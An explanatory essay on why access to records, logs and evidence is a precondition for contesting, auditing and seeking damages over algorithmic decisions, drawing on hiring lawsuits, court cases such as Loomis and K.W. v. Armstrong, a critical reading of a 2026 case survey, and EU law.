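# Information rights as the gateway to AI accountability: why contestation, audit and liability depend on first learning what a system did

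## What is a gateway right, and which remedies depend on it?

A gateway right is valuable mainly because people cannot use other rights or remedies without it. In debates about artificial intelligence, the usual candidates are information rights, which are legal entitlements to receive or demand facts about a system or its conduct. Someone harmed by an AI system can challenge the decision, ask for an outside examination of the system, or sue. Legislators and scholars have argued since the late 1960s, at first about paper files and credit bureaus, that people must learn what happened to them before such remedies are useful.

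Hiring shows the problem well. Erin Kistler, who has about 19 years' experience in product and project management, applied online for two jobs at PayPal around 17 December 2025 and got no interview or offer. In January 2026 she and another applicant, Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold AI, whose recruiting software large employers use. In their complaint, *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc* (2026), they allege that the software collects data about applicants from their applications and from online sources and gives each one a "Match Score" from 0 to 5 for the job. Employers see a ranked list and typically read only the top. Eightfold disputes this. In a July 2026 court brief, summarised in MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026), the company said it compiles no dossiers from third-party sources and sells no reports.

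Kistler points to one visible sign of Eightfold's involvement: the web address of the application page contained "eightfold.ai/careers". An equally qualified applicant who overlooked it would know only that PayPal did not call. Most applicants are probably in that position, since Fortune (2026), reporting on the lawsuit, noted that AI decision-making in hiring still happens mostly without job seekers' knowledge. Even Kistler does not know her score. Her lawyers plead "upon information and belief" that Eightfold scored her, a phrase used for facts that a plaintiff has grounds to suspect but cannot yet show.

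In principle the unaware applicant has three remedies. Contestation means that an affected person challenges a particular decision before the organisation, an agency or a court. She might ask PayPal to look again because the profile behind her score had her job history wrong. In an audit, someone other than the team that built a system examines it against stated criteria. An auditor could compare scores across thousands of applicants to see whether older ones do worse. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm caused. Kistler and Bhaumik seek it under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), a 1970 US statute. A company that breaks the statute's rules on consumer reports can owe between $100 and $1,000 for each violation, plus punitive damages.

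Five kinds of information bear on these remedies:

- **Personal data** is any information relating to an identifiable person. Here it includes her CV, whatever Eightfold collected about her, and arguably the score itself.
- **Logs** are time-stamped records, written as the system runs, of what it received, produced and did. A log could show her score that day and whether a recruiter ever opened her file.
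- **Model documentation** is what a developer publishes about a system's uses, tests and limits, often as a "model card" or "system card".
- **Training-data provenance** is the record of where training data came from and on what terms the developer obtained it. Eightfold's engineers have described training on tens of millions of past pairings of candidates and jobs with known outcomes, so old hiring preferences could carry over into new scores.
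- **Incident reports** are notices to an authority, an affected party or the public that a system caused or nearly caused harm.

The applicant mostly needs her personal data and the log of her application to contest her rejection. An auditor can learn little from one person's file and needs the documentation, the provenance record and the logs of many applicants. A claimant for damages may need all of these records and incident reports as well, because she has to connect a fault in the system to her loss and may first learn of the fault from a report about somebody else.

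### Where the idea comes from

The Senate report on the bill that became the FCRA already made this argument in 1969, warning that a person who does not know that he lost a job because of a credit report "has no opportunity to be confronted with the charges against him". Scholarship of the period also used the language of the criminal trial. Mahieu (2021), in *The Right of Access to Personal Data*, traces the justification for letting people see their own records to Alan Westin, a professor of public law at Columbia University. In *Privacy and Freedom* (1967), Westin proposed that people have a right to be notified when information goes into a file, to examine the file, to challenge its accuracy, to have the challenge recorded and, in some cases, to have information deleted. Notice comes first in that list, and the challenge depends on it. Westin also expected record-keepers to take more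 care if they knew that people could see their own files.

Five years later, Westin and Michael Baker made the right to see one's record central to *Databanks in a Free Society*. They grounded it in due process, the procedural safeguards that check arbitrary power over individuals. Due process lets a defendant learn the evidence in advance and contest it. Westin and Baker wanted the same for anyone whom an institution judges on the basis of a file, in welfare, education or lending, and ideally against private firms as well as the state. Such safeguards are justified because they expose error and bias, and because they respect people's dignity by giving them a part in decisions about themselves. After visiting databank sites and interviewing staff, Westin and Baker concluded that automation had left people's rights much as they were, since files that had been closed to people on paper stayed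 closed in electronic form. Their argument for access therefore did not rest on the arrival of computers.

Their leading example was Mrs. Tarver, who received welfare. A caseworker wrote a report accusing her of abusing her child, and the report went to a juvenile court that was deciding whether she would keep custody. The court cleared her. She then asked for the file, because other officials might still rely on it, and the department refused. She sued with the help of the American Civil Liberties Union and lost. Unlike the unaware applicant, Mrs. Tarver knew that the file existed and roughly what was in it, but she still could not correct it.

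Much of the later literature instead explains access as a form of control over one's personal information. Mahieu finds little support for this in the history. Control in that sense is mainly about keeping information private and sharing it by consent, and access played a small part in the theories built on it. The German Constitutional Court's 1983 census decision, the classic statement of "informational self-determination", treated access as a safeguard for effective legal protection. Statistical offices had to record every transfer of data, and citizens could inspect those records and so go to court. The purpose of access affects how far the right should reach. If the aim is control, the applicant's strongest claim is to the data she handed over, whereas if it is due process, her claim extends to whatever the decision rested on, including the software's inferences and scores.

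Stefano Rodotà, an Italian legal scholar and later the first chairman of Italy's data protection authority, gave access a more political purpose in 1973. He thought computers would multiply existing abuses and wanted people to use access collectively to bring powerful institutions under social control. This collective use is closer to audit than to an individual complaint. Rodotà later proposed the amendment that put access to personal data into the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights.

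The clearest judicial statement of the gateway idea comes from a case about a credit file. In December 2018 an Austrian resident known as F.F. sent an access request to CRIF, an agency that supplies information on people's creditworthiness. An access request is a demand under data-protection law for the data an organisation holds about a person and for information on how it uses them. F.F. asked for copies of the emails and database extracts that contained his data, but CRIF sent a summary list. The Austrian data protection authority thought this was enough. F.F. went to court, and the Austrian judges put the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

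In *F.F. v Österreichische Datenschutzbehörde* (2023), case C-487/21, the CJEU ruled that a person must receive a "faithful and intelligible reproduction" of all their personal data. This does not create a free-standing right to documents, but the organisation must hand over extracts, or even whole documents, if the person could not otherwise exercise their rights effectively. The Court came close to stating the gateway idea when it described access as "necessary to enable" people to have data corrected or erased, to restrict or object to its use, and to bring a claim for damage. These remedies cover contestation and liability but not audit, as one would expect of a right limited to one person's data.

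Two other points in the judgment would help a European applicant in the same position. The Court treated the results of processing, such as an assessment of someone's creditworthiness, as personal data, and the same reasoning seems to cover an employability score. It also held that when an organisation generates data from other data, the context is essential to understanding the generated data. The organisation may still invoke trade secrets and other people's rights. Courts must then balance these against the applicant's claim, but the result should not be a refusal to provide any information.

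The law firm Bird & Bird, in *New CJEU Judgment on Access Requests by Data Subjects*, described access after this ruling as a "gateway right" for exercising the others. The label fits if it means that access is mainly, not only, a gateway. A few months later, in *FT Copies of medical records* (2023), the CJEU held that a patient could have a first free copy of his records even if he wanted them for some purpose other than checking whether the processing was lawful. People therefore don't have to name a remedy before they ask for access.

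### Three versions of the claim

The gateway claim about AI is that an affected person, or someone acting on her behalf, cannot use contestation, audit or liability without knowing certain facts about what the system did. This claim can mean three different things.

- **Necessity:** no remedy succeeds unless someone obtains the facts at some point.
- **Priority:** someone must have the facts before starting on the remedy.
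- **Sufficiency:** once someone has the facts, the remedy follows.

Information is necessary for a remedy if the remedy cannot succeed without it, and sufficient if having it guarantees that the remedy succeeds. It is prior if it is necessary and someone must also have it before attempting the remedy. Neither necessity nor priority implies sufficiency.

In a lawsuit, information can be necessary without having to come first. Kistler sued without knowing her score, and she may get it through discovery, the court-supervised process by which one party to a lawsuit obtains evidence from the other. Before suing, she needed to know only that Eightfold's software was involved and whom to sue. Priority is therefore very plausible for a small set of facts (that a system exists, and who runs it) and weaker for the rest, at least where a court can order disclosure. The case for priority is stronger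 outside court. Under the FCRA, an employer who intends to reject someone because of a consumer report must first give that person a copy. This order makes sense because a correction is worth little once someone else has the job.

The person with the facts can also be someone other than the victim. Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday, another supplier of hiring software, alleges, among other things, discrimination against applicants over 40. In May 2025 the court allowed other applicants to be notified so that they could join the age claim, and more than 15,000 did. Some of them may have first learned from that notice that software had played any part.

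No one seriously argues that learning what a system did is enough to secure a remedy. Stewart (2026), who surveyed 168 legal cases in *Beyond Explanation*, calls access to evidence a precondition but not a guarantee. A person may have the facts and still have no remedy, as when a platform gives a user the details of a removed post but offers no appeal, or a credit bureau admits a mistake but doesn't correct the record. The claim that disclosure is necessary can also be challenged, since a legislature can write remedies that don't require it, for instance by presuming that the company is at fault until it proves otherwise.

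### Six conditions

For a single applicant the claim comes down to a chain of conditions, all of which have to hold:

1. The system made a record of what it did with her application.
2. Someone kept the record until she asked for it.
3. She knows that a system was involved.
4. She can obtain the record.
5. She can make sense of it.
6. A forum, whether the employer, an agency or a court, will act on it.

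As a hypothetical example, if each of the six conditions held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all six would hold together about 53% of the time. If people knew about the system only 10% of the time and the other five conditions stayed at 90%, the figure would fall to about 6%. Perfecting those five, with better explanations and longer retention, for example, would raise it only to 10%, because most people still wouldn't know to ask.

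An applicant who does not know that an AI tool screened her will not send an access request, dispute a report or call a lawyer, however good her records and legal case might be. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a Reuters report, cites surveys in which more than 80% of US employers use AI tools in hiring, yet there has been little litigation. Experts have suggested that one cause is applicants' ignorance and another is the difficulty of suing over new technology. This is conjecture, and it is hard to test because nobody can count the lawsuits that people did not know they could bring.

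Her ignorance also puts the record at risk, because the company may have no particular reason to keep it until she complains. The Workday case shows why the record may matter. To belong to the age collective, a member must show that Workday's AI "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them. In November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday asked the judge to break up the collective, saying there is no evidence that its AI scored the members. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) gives the hearing date as 9 March 2027. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software, and each customer switches on and configures the disputed features. A person can therefore know that an employer used Workday without knowing whether any AI processed their application. Workday may be right about many of the 15,000 claimants,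 but without a record of which features were running for which application, neither side could prove whether the AI scored a particular person.

Suppose instead that the applicant does notice the web address, and that Eightfold has kept everything. She can obtain the record under the FCRA only if Eightfold counts as a "consumer reporting agency", and Eightfold argues that it is a software company. If the courts agree, she has no right under that statute to see and correct a report, regardless of what the software did.

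If she does get the record, it may be only a number. Eightfold says its Match Score measures how well a candidate fits a job as the employer has calibrated it, and is not a stand-alone score for the person. She can learn almost nothing from a 2.5 unless she also has the calibration and some idea of how others scored.

Even if she understands all of it, she may find nobody to act. Suppose her records showed that the software marks down applicants over 40, although no one intended it to. The relevant legal theory is disparate impact, under which a neutral practice can be unlawful because it falls harder on a protected group. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that in April 2025 President Trump directed the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency for job discrimination, to stop using that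 theory to enforce civil rights laws. Private plaintiffs such as Mobley can still argue it in court if they can find a lawyer and pay for the case.

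## How often do challenges succeed without access to evidence?

Challenges very rarely succeed without access to evidence, according to a survey Stewart published in March 2026. People without access won 1 of 11 resolved cases, while people with some access won 101 of 109. This gap supports the gateway claim, but less strongly than it first appears, because part of it comes from how he chose and coded the cases.

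### How the study worked

To find challenges to algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025, Stewart searched the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis and reviewed about 800 results. He added enforcement actions by US federal agencies, and cases he found through academic surveys, journalists and advocacy groups. He included a case only if an algorithm had played a material role in a decision that harmed identifiable people, and someone had challenged that decision through a legal, regulatory or formal administrative channel. The resulting 168 cases cover employment, housing, healthcare, criminal justice, government benefits, credit and insurance, and online platforms. About four-fifths are American.

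He graded each case by how much the challengers managed to see. Full access meant they had the input data, the outputs, and either the algorithm's logic or enough comparable cases to argue that different inputs would have changed the result. Partial access meant they had outputs, or could infer a pattern from aggregate data, but lacked the inputs or the logic. No access meant the system stayed opaque throughout. He counted a case as a success if it ended in a judgment for the plaintiff, an injunction, a formal finding by a regulator, or a settlement of at least $50,000, a minimum that excludes nuisance settlements.

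| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Ongoing | Success rate, resolved cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 | 88% (45 of 51) |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 | 97% (56 of 58) |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% (1 of 11) |

### Two gates

People with full access did slightly worse than people with partial access. All six full-access losses were lawsuits against online platforms. Stewart explains these losses by distinguishing two gates that a challenge has to pass. The challenger must be able to obtain evidence (the procedural gate), and the law must recognise the claim that the evidence supports (the doctrinal gate). In *Gonzalez v. Google* and *Force v. Facebook*, for example, victims of terrorist attacks and their families argued that recommendation algorithms had amplified extremist content. Stewart says the courts examined those algorithms fully, but the plaintiffs still lost because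 of Section 230, a 1996 US provision that shields online services from most liability for what their users post.

The distinction is useful, but the six cases fit it less well than he suggests. Courts resolved all of them at the pleading stage, where a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether they would be enough in law. The plaintiffs had not yet obtained discovery, so "full access" overstates what they had. Section 230 also didn't decide all six cases. The Supreme Court decided *Twitter v. Taamneh* under an anti-terrorism statute, and declined to rule on Section 230 in *Gonzalez*. The cases show that better evidence doesn't help a plaintiff whose claim the law rejects, but not that plaintiffs must get past the evidence barrier before the doctrinal one, because here the courts ruled on the law before any plaintiff reached discovery.

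### Problems with the numbers

Stewart did all the coding himself. He recoded 50 cases after two weeks and gave 47 of them the same grade for access. This shows that he is consistent, but not that another coder would give the same grades.

His rule for borderline cases is a bigger problem. He coded plaintiffs as having partial access if they could state a specific, testable claim, such as that a system penalises applicants over 50, and as having none if they said only that the system was biased. But courts are more likely to dismiss vague claims than specific ones, whatever documents the plaintiffs have seen. The coding rule itself therefore creates some of the correlation between access and success.

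Losing can also cause a lack of access, because a plaintiff whose case ends early never gets to discovery. In five of the 13 losses without access on the study's case list, the stated reason has little to do with evidence. These challengers had no forum, though they may also have lacked evidence. In three of the cases, courts enforced arbitration agreements against ride-hailing drivers, and in the other two, the Federal Trade Commission took no action on complaints.

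The choice of cases skews the result in the same direction. Stewart included enforcement actions by agencies only if they ended in a consent decree (a settlement with the force of a court order), a large settlement or a formal finding. Agencies can compel companies to produce evidence, so this rule adds cases that had access and were almost certain to count as successes. The list also includes an internal Amazon hiring tool that the company dropped after an audit, with no obvious challenger, and what looks like the same audit of New York City's hiring-algorithm law entered twice. Even with all 34 resolved government cases removed, though, challenges succeeded in 67 of 74 cases with access to evidence and 1 of 13 without it.

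Stewart acknowledges other selection effects that are harder to correct. Lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove, and people without evidence may not realise that they have a claim. The cases that reach court without access to evidence are therefore probably stronger than average, and the study may understate how much lack of evidence hurts plaintiffs. But judges may order disclosure more readily in cases that already look strong, and plaintiffs who get the evidence and find nothing wrong may drop their cases before there is a result to count. Both effects would make access look more helpful than it is.

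The effect of evidence is also difficult to separate from that of money, because well-funded litigants presumably have better lawyers as well as better evidence. The paper's text says that government agencies and public interest organisations had access to evidence in all 85 of their resolved cases. Its appendix says they had access in 85 of 89 and lost the other four. Either way, there are few or no cases without access for comparison. Among private plaintiffs, 17 of 23 won with access and 1 of 9 won without it. All six losses with access were in the platform cases.

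The figures disagree elsewhere too. If the platform cases explain every full-access loss, then leaving them out should make the full-access success rate 45 of 45, but the text gives 97%. The number of resolved cases without access is 11 in one table and 13 in two others. The case list gives 94 successes in 101 cases with access and 1 in 14 without. Part of the difference comes from three lawsuits, over Redfin, Macy's and LinkedIn, which the text describes as losses despite access but the list records as having no access. Moving them to the group with access changes the rates to 94 of 104 with access and 1 of 11 without.

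The two success rates stay far apart however the cases are counted, but the unresolved cases could bring them closer. Seventeen of the 28 no-access cases are still running. If all of those succeeded and every pending case with access failed, the rates would be 64% without access and 72% with it. That is very unlikely, but it shows how much the comparison depends on the 11 resolved no-access cases. Even if those 11 were a random sample, one success among them would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 41%.

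I would therefore claim only that, among the challenges a researcher could find, very few have succeeded while the system stayed opaque. We can't tell from the study how many of the failed challenges would have won with better evidence, and Stewart himself calls his results diagnostic rather than causal. Independent coders could test the pattern on a larger collection, such as AI on Trial, which holds 500 court and administrative cases from 39 countries and jurisdictions, according to Tech Policy Press' *Beyond Regulation*.

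### Loomis: a score without a formula

Individual judgments show the effect of evidence on a case better than the totals do. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending. Loomis was rated high risk on all three scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, and imposed consecutive sentences of four and seven years, with six of those years in confinement.

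Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, treats the weighting of factors as a trade secret. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that this violated due process because he could not check a score's accuracy without knowing how the tool produced it. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin disagreed. Loomis had the same copy of the report as the judge, with 21 questions and answers about his past, including the number of his previous arrests. He could have corrected any wrong answer or argued that other facts made the score misleading. The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS as long as it does not determine the sentence, and required future reports to include written warnings, including one that the developer has kept the weighting secret.

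This reasoning addresses errors in the inputs but not errors in the formula. Because the formula was secret, Loomis and the state could not agree on how COMPAS used gender. Loomis thought gender counted as a risk factor, while the state said the tool only compared men with other men. In a concurring opinion, Justice Shirley Abrahamson called the court's own lack of understanding of COMPAS "a significant problem". Stewart attributes the phrase to the court and applies it to the tool's opacity. The judges had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers. The court had also refused, over Abrahamson's dissent, to accept a brief from Northpointe about the tool.

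Stewart codes Loomis as a loss without access. By Stewart's own definitions, the case should probably be coded as partial access, since Loomis saw his scores and most of what went into them. Seeing the formula might not have changed his sentence, even if it had let him prove the score wrong, because the sentencing judge later said that the sentence would have been exactly the same if the report had never mentioned COMPAS.

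### iTutorGroup: evidence from outside

Applicants can sometimes produce evidence without seeing any of a company's records. In May 2022 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) sued iTutorGroup, which hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. EEOC (2022) alleged that the company had programmed its recruitment software to reject more than 200 older applicants automatically. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *EEOC Secures First Workplace Artificial Intelligence Settlement* reports that a rejected applicant applied again with a more recent date of birth, left everything else the same, and got an interview offer.

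iTutorGroup denied wrongdoing but settled early for $365,000, the sum that EEOC (2023) announced, or roughly $1,800 for each rejected applicant. A court approved the decree on 8 September 2023, according to Akin Gump's *EEOC Settles Over Recruiting Software in Possible First Ever AI-Related Case*.

The word "possible" in that title is justified because, as Seyfarth, another law firm, points out, the complaint does not mention artificial intelligence or machine learning. It alleges only that the software asked for a date of birth and rejected women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. This is about the easiest kind of system to test from outside, because it compares one input with one threshold and the applicant sees the result. An applicant would learn much less by applying a second time through a system like Eightfold's, whose scores applicants never see. The EEOC, unlike an applicant,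 can also demand an employer's records during an investigation.

### K.W. v. Armstrong: errors in the records

Disclosure made a bigger difference in Idaho. Medicaid, the US public health insurance scheme for people with low incomes or disabilities, paid for about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities there to receive care at home instead of in an institution. Each year an assessor recorded each person's needs, and software used this record to calculate a budget. When the state cut some of these budgets in 2011, its notices did not properly explain why, and recipients sued.

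The Idaho plaintiffs won their first victories before they had shown that the tool was faulty. The court blocked the cuts because people could not challenge a reduction that nobody had explained to them. A class-wide injunction restored more than $16 million in assistance, according to *Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance to adults*, a statement by the ACLU of Idaho, which represented the class. The court also required the state to provide documents behind the budget calculations, and the plaintiffs' lawyers questioned state staff under oath.

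The results appear in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a decision of the US District Court for the District of Idaho. The state started with 3,512 participants' records and discarded more than a third of them as plainly wrong. One remaining record gave a single person's budget as $24 million. The statistical software could use only 733 records, about a fifth of the original number, and one region was substantially underrepresented. Officials knew that the tool needed recalculating every year but had not done it, and they had never checked how many people received too little. The state itself estimated that the tool might give inadequate budgets to as many as 15% of participants. While the state still offered human review, 62% of reconsidered budgets went up, although the people who asked for a review were probably those with the most to complain about.

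The court held that a tool this unreliable arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits and so violated due process. It also called the plaintiffs' understanding of the tool "crucial" to their winning arguments. Of the four cases, this one is probably the best evidence for the gateway claim, because nobody could have found those errors from a budget notice.

In the same decision, the court found that restricting access to the assessment booklet was a separate violation. Assessors used the 20-page booklet to score people's abilities and behaviour, and a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Participants could look at particular questions and answers but could not copy them or use the booklet at an appeal hearing, because its publisher feared that it would lose sales and that participants would be coached. The court ruled that the risk of uncorrected errors outweighed these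 concerns, which a protective order limiting the booklet's use could largely address.

Documents alone were not enough for these participants. Almost 39% had no legal guardian or conservator, and a service coordinator told the court that none of her clients could handle an appeal without help. The court therefore required the state to secure a competent representative for each participant before confirming a cut.

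Winning the case did not produce a working system either. The parties settled in 2016, and the state agreed to develop a replacement. In September 2023, a judge ruled that the state could not keep participants from seeing the manual for a tool it was considering (ACLU of Idaho, 2023). According to the ACLU of Idaho's case page, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the state has yet to implement a fair system, and the court appointed a special master in 2024 to speed up the work. Stewart's list correctly records the case as a success but omits the wait of at least eight years for a fair system.

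### Houston: secrecy as the violation

The Houston teachers' case, which is not in Stewart's sample, is harder to reconcile with the gateway claim. From 2011 the Houston Independent School District rated many of its teachers partly by their students' progress in standardised tests. SAS, a private software company, calculated the scores by comparing this progress with the state average. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and it cited low scores as a reason for dismissal. The teachers' union and several teachers sued in 2014.

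SAS kept its algorithms secret from both the district and the teachers. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas noted that the district did not verify or audit the scores, and that the district conceded no teacher could reproduce one. The plaintiffs' expert, who had much more access to the code than any teacher would, could not reproduce them either. The district admitted that mistakes could happen, and the court found that the district would not promptly correct even a known mistake.

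Due process entitled the teachers to reasons for dismissal detailed enough to let them show an error, so they did not need to prove that any particular score was wrong. The court found that they had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation" of their scores. It rejected their other constitutional claims, including one that the scores had no rational connection with good teaching, but let them go to trial on the claim that secrecy kept them from checking their scores.

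The district settled in October 2017. Education Week (2017) reported that value-added scores had made up a significant part of teachers' evaluations. According to *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from the AFT, a national teachers' union, the district agreed not to dismiss any teacher based on a value-added score that the teacher could not independently test or challenge. It also paid $237,000 towards legal fees and expenses.

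Houston is a counterexample to the gateway claim if that claim means people must learn what a system did before they can get a remedy. The teachers never found out how SAS had calculated their scores, and they based their case on that. But they did need to know that the scores existed, that the district used them in dismissals, and that nobody could check them.

This exception is narrow. Constitutional due process binds public bodies, and it helped these teachers because the law treats a secure public job as a form of property. Someone who applies for a job at PayPal, a private employer, has no such right. The teachers also asked only for an order stopping the district from using the scores, not for damages. A teacher who wanted lost wages would probably have had to show that a correct score would have saved the job, which would again require the data and the code.

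The courts in Houston and Loomis reached opposite results about similar secrecy. The most persuasive difference is how much the score affected the outcome. Loomis could check his answers, and the judge said that COMPAS made no difference to his sentence, whereas a Houston teacher could lose their job over a low score that neither side could verify. Secrecy seems easiest to challenge when the hidden calculation clearly decides the outcome. But to show that it does, a person may need to know something about how the organisation reached its decision.

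### California: pressure instead of proof

Only one challenge in Stewart's count succeeded without access to evidence, and it did not depend on a court's findings. In 2021 California's Employment Development Department, which pays unemployment benefits, reversed mass lockouts of claimants during a crackdown on fraud. Stewart attributes the reversal to public outcry and pressure from legislators, and says the department abandoned the system. If this case is excluded as political, no challenge without access in his table succeeded.

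Political pressure can work without much information about an algorithm, but it works better against some harms than others. People who lose their benefits notice at once, and thousands of them can complain to their representatives in the same week. Rejected job applicants, by contrast, usually don't know who else the software turned down.

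## Is an explanation enough to contest a decision?

A person can learn from an explanation why an organisation decided against her, but to contest the decision she has to show that it was wrong, and explanations rarely contain the evidence for that. Stewart gives the example of a woman whose loan application a lender rejects for "insufficient credit history and high debt-to-income ratio". She understands the reasons, but she can't check whether the lender calculated the ratio correctly, test whether a lower ratio would have changed the decision, or compare herself with people who got loans.

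In Stewart's survey, challengers with access to evidence did far better than those without. The survey also recorded how well each organisation had explained itself. Challengers with access won 94% of resolved cases after a detailed explanation, 92% after a partial one and 94% after none. All four challengers who had a detailed explanation but no access lost. He concludes that explanations add little when people have evidence and can't replace it when they don't. But four cases are too few to show that a good explanation is useless by itself, because even if half of all such challenges succeeded, all four would fail about one time in sixteen.

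### Five points of failure

Lack of evidence is one of five points at which, in Stewart's account, a challenge can break down:

1. **Opacity.** An employer rejects an application and gives no reason.
2. **Explanation without evidence.** The loan applicant hears about her debt ratio but cannot check it.
3. **Evidence without a forum.** A platform tells a user which post it removed and when, but offers no appeal.
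4. **A forum without standards.** A platform hears appeals, but its reviewers have no published criteria or precedents, so the user doesn't know what she has to prove.
5. **Standards without a remedy.** A successful challenge changes nothing. Houston teachers with a known mistake in their scores were close to this position.

Better explanations help only with opacity, and a right to evidence is of little use to someone who has nowhere to bring a challenge. Stewart classed lack of evidence as the main obstacle in 126 of his 168 cases and opacity in only about 7%, though that share may understate opacity because people who get no reasons at all seldom sue. In his account, a challenger must also pass each of the five points to reach the next. The Houston teachers are an exception, because they based their challenge on the secrecy of their scores.

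### What European law provides

European law contains a right to contest some automated decisions and a right to an explanation of some AI-assisted ones. Neither clearly includes evidence.

The right to contest is in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. The article lets organisations make significant decisions about people by solely automated means only in limited circumstances, such as when the person has explicitly consented. Article 22(3) then entitles that person to have a human intervene, to express their point of view and "to contest the decision". It does not mention an explanation. Recital 71 does, but recitals are introductory passages that help courts interpret a law and are usually not binding. Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, call the article and recital together a "strange mishmash of texts" that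 cannot firmly support a right to an explanation.

The word "solely" excludes many people. If a recruiter glances at the software's ranking before rejecting someone, the employer can argue that a human made the decision. Edwards and Veale thought very few important systems ran without any human involvement, although the human's part was often nominal. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) notes that partly automated decisions carry many of the same risks of discrimination. Staff may lack the time or skill to disagree with a computer, or may follow its advice to avoid responsibility.

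The CJEU narrowed this gap in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, which held that a credit agency's automated score can itself be the decision if the lender relies heavily on it. An applicant may therefore be able to use Article 22 even if a bank employee signed the refusal. Stewart points out that the Court did not address whether the applicant may test the scoring system.

France has gone further for government decisions. Under a 2016 law that Edwards and Veale describe, a person can ask how far an algorithm contributed to an administrative decision, even if the algorithm only supported an official's judgment. The authority must also disclose the data, their source, and the parameters it applied to that person's case, with their weights where appropriate. Eric Loomis asked for such weights and did not get them. The law does not cover private companies or areas such as national security.

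Article 86 of the EU AI Act also covers decisions in which a human took part. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, it applies when a deployer (an organisation that uses an AI system) bases a decision on the output of a listed high-risk system. The list includes systems used in employment, education and access to essential services. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

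Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium, tells businesses in a manual on Article 86 that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or take legal action. But Article 86 does not entitle anyone to data, a test or a review, so it addresses only one of the five points of failure, opacity. It also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and AlgoSoc argues that it therefore remains secondary to the GDPR. Few people can use Article 86 before 2 December 2027, when the rules for classifying the listed systems as high-risk start to apply, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

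A Bulgarian phone customer has already tried to use Article 86 of the AI Act in court. When the company sued him over unpaid bills, he argued that the article covered its automatic calculation of fees, according to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision-making* (2025). The Sofia District Court sent the CJEU 17 questions. The first, in EUR-Lex's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025), is whether a customer has a right to know how the company generated his invoices and from what parameters. The CJEU rejected a later request from the same court as manifestly inadmissible because it contained too little information, according to EUR-Lex's *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II* (2026).

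In another case, C-245/25, a national court is asking whether an expert's check of an AI system's output satisfies the right to an explanation, according to EU Law Radar. If it does, a person could receive a professional's assurance instead of reasons. Smith (2026) wrote in May, in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, that neither C-806/24 nor C-245/25 could yet succeed on Article 86.

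### Testing the model with altered inputs

Stewart proposes a right he calls counterfactual interrogation. After a decision in which an algorithm played a material part, the person affected has 30 days to request access to a test version of the system. She can submit up to 50 altered versions of her application. For each, she receives a score, a confidence interval and a percentile rank, but no details of the model's internals, its training data or other applicants.

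Many researchers have worked on counterfactual explanations, such as "you would have been approved if your income were $5,000 higher". The organisation giving the explanation chooses which fact to change, so it can avoid facts that would embarrass it. Counterfactual interrogation instead lets the applicant choose which fact to change.

The organisation must run her tests on the model version that made the decision, because a later version might hide a fault or introduce a new one. If the organisation has not kept the old version, Stewart proposes that the adjudicator presume in her favour. He compares this to an adverse inference, in which a court concludes that evidence a party failed to keep would have hurt its case.

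She has grounds for appeal if the results meet any of four criteria:

- A change moves her across the line between rejection and acceptance.
- A change moves her rank by more than 15 percentile points.
- She is within 10 percentile points of the threshold, and a change moves her by more than 5.
- At least three changes have effects that fit a known pattern of discrimination, such as lower scores for terms associated with age.

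Stewart's worked example is a fictional applicant called Maria, who is 58 and applies for a senior engineering job. The employer's software gives her 0.42, and she needed 0.60. She changes one thing at a time:

| Change to the application | New score | Reaches 0.60? |
|---|---|---|
| Graduation year, from 1991 to 2011 | 0.71 | Yes |
| Name, from Maria Gonzalez to Michael Gordon | 0.58 | No |
| "25 years enterprise" to "extensive full-stack" | 0.64 | Yes |
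| "J2EE, SOAP" to "Spring Boot, REST" | 0.69 | Yes |

Maria was 0.18 short of the threshold. Changing her graduation year adds 0.29, which alone would have got her through, so she can appeal under the first criterion. Changing her name adds 0.16, which leaves her 0.02 short. The name change could still count if it moved her rank far enough, but the example gives no percentiles. The employer then has to justify the differences, and Maria gets relief only if it cannot.

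An employer could probably justify some of these changes. Spring Boot and REST are different technologies from J2EE and SOAP, so the last change gives Maria skills she may not have. "Full-stack" also describes different work from "enterprise". The change of graduation year is much harder to defend, because it mainly makes her look 20 years younger. But the altered application describes someone who graduated in 2011 and has 25 years' experience. The model may have seen few such people in training, so some of the jump could come from that odd combination. Stewart accepts that people will disagree about which changes should make no difference, and leaves the question to an adjudicator.

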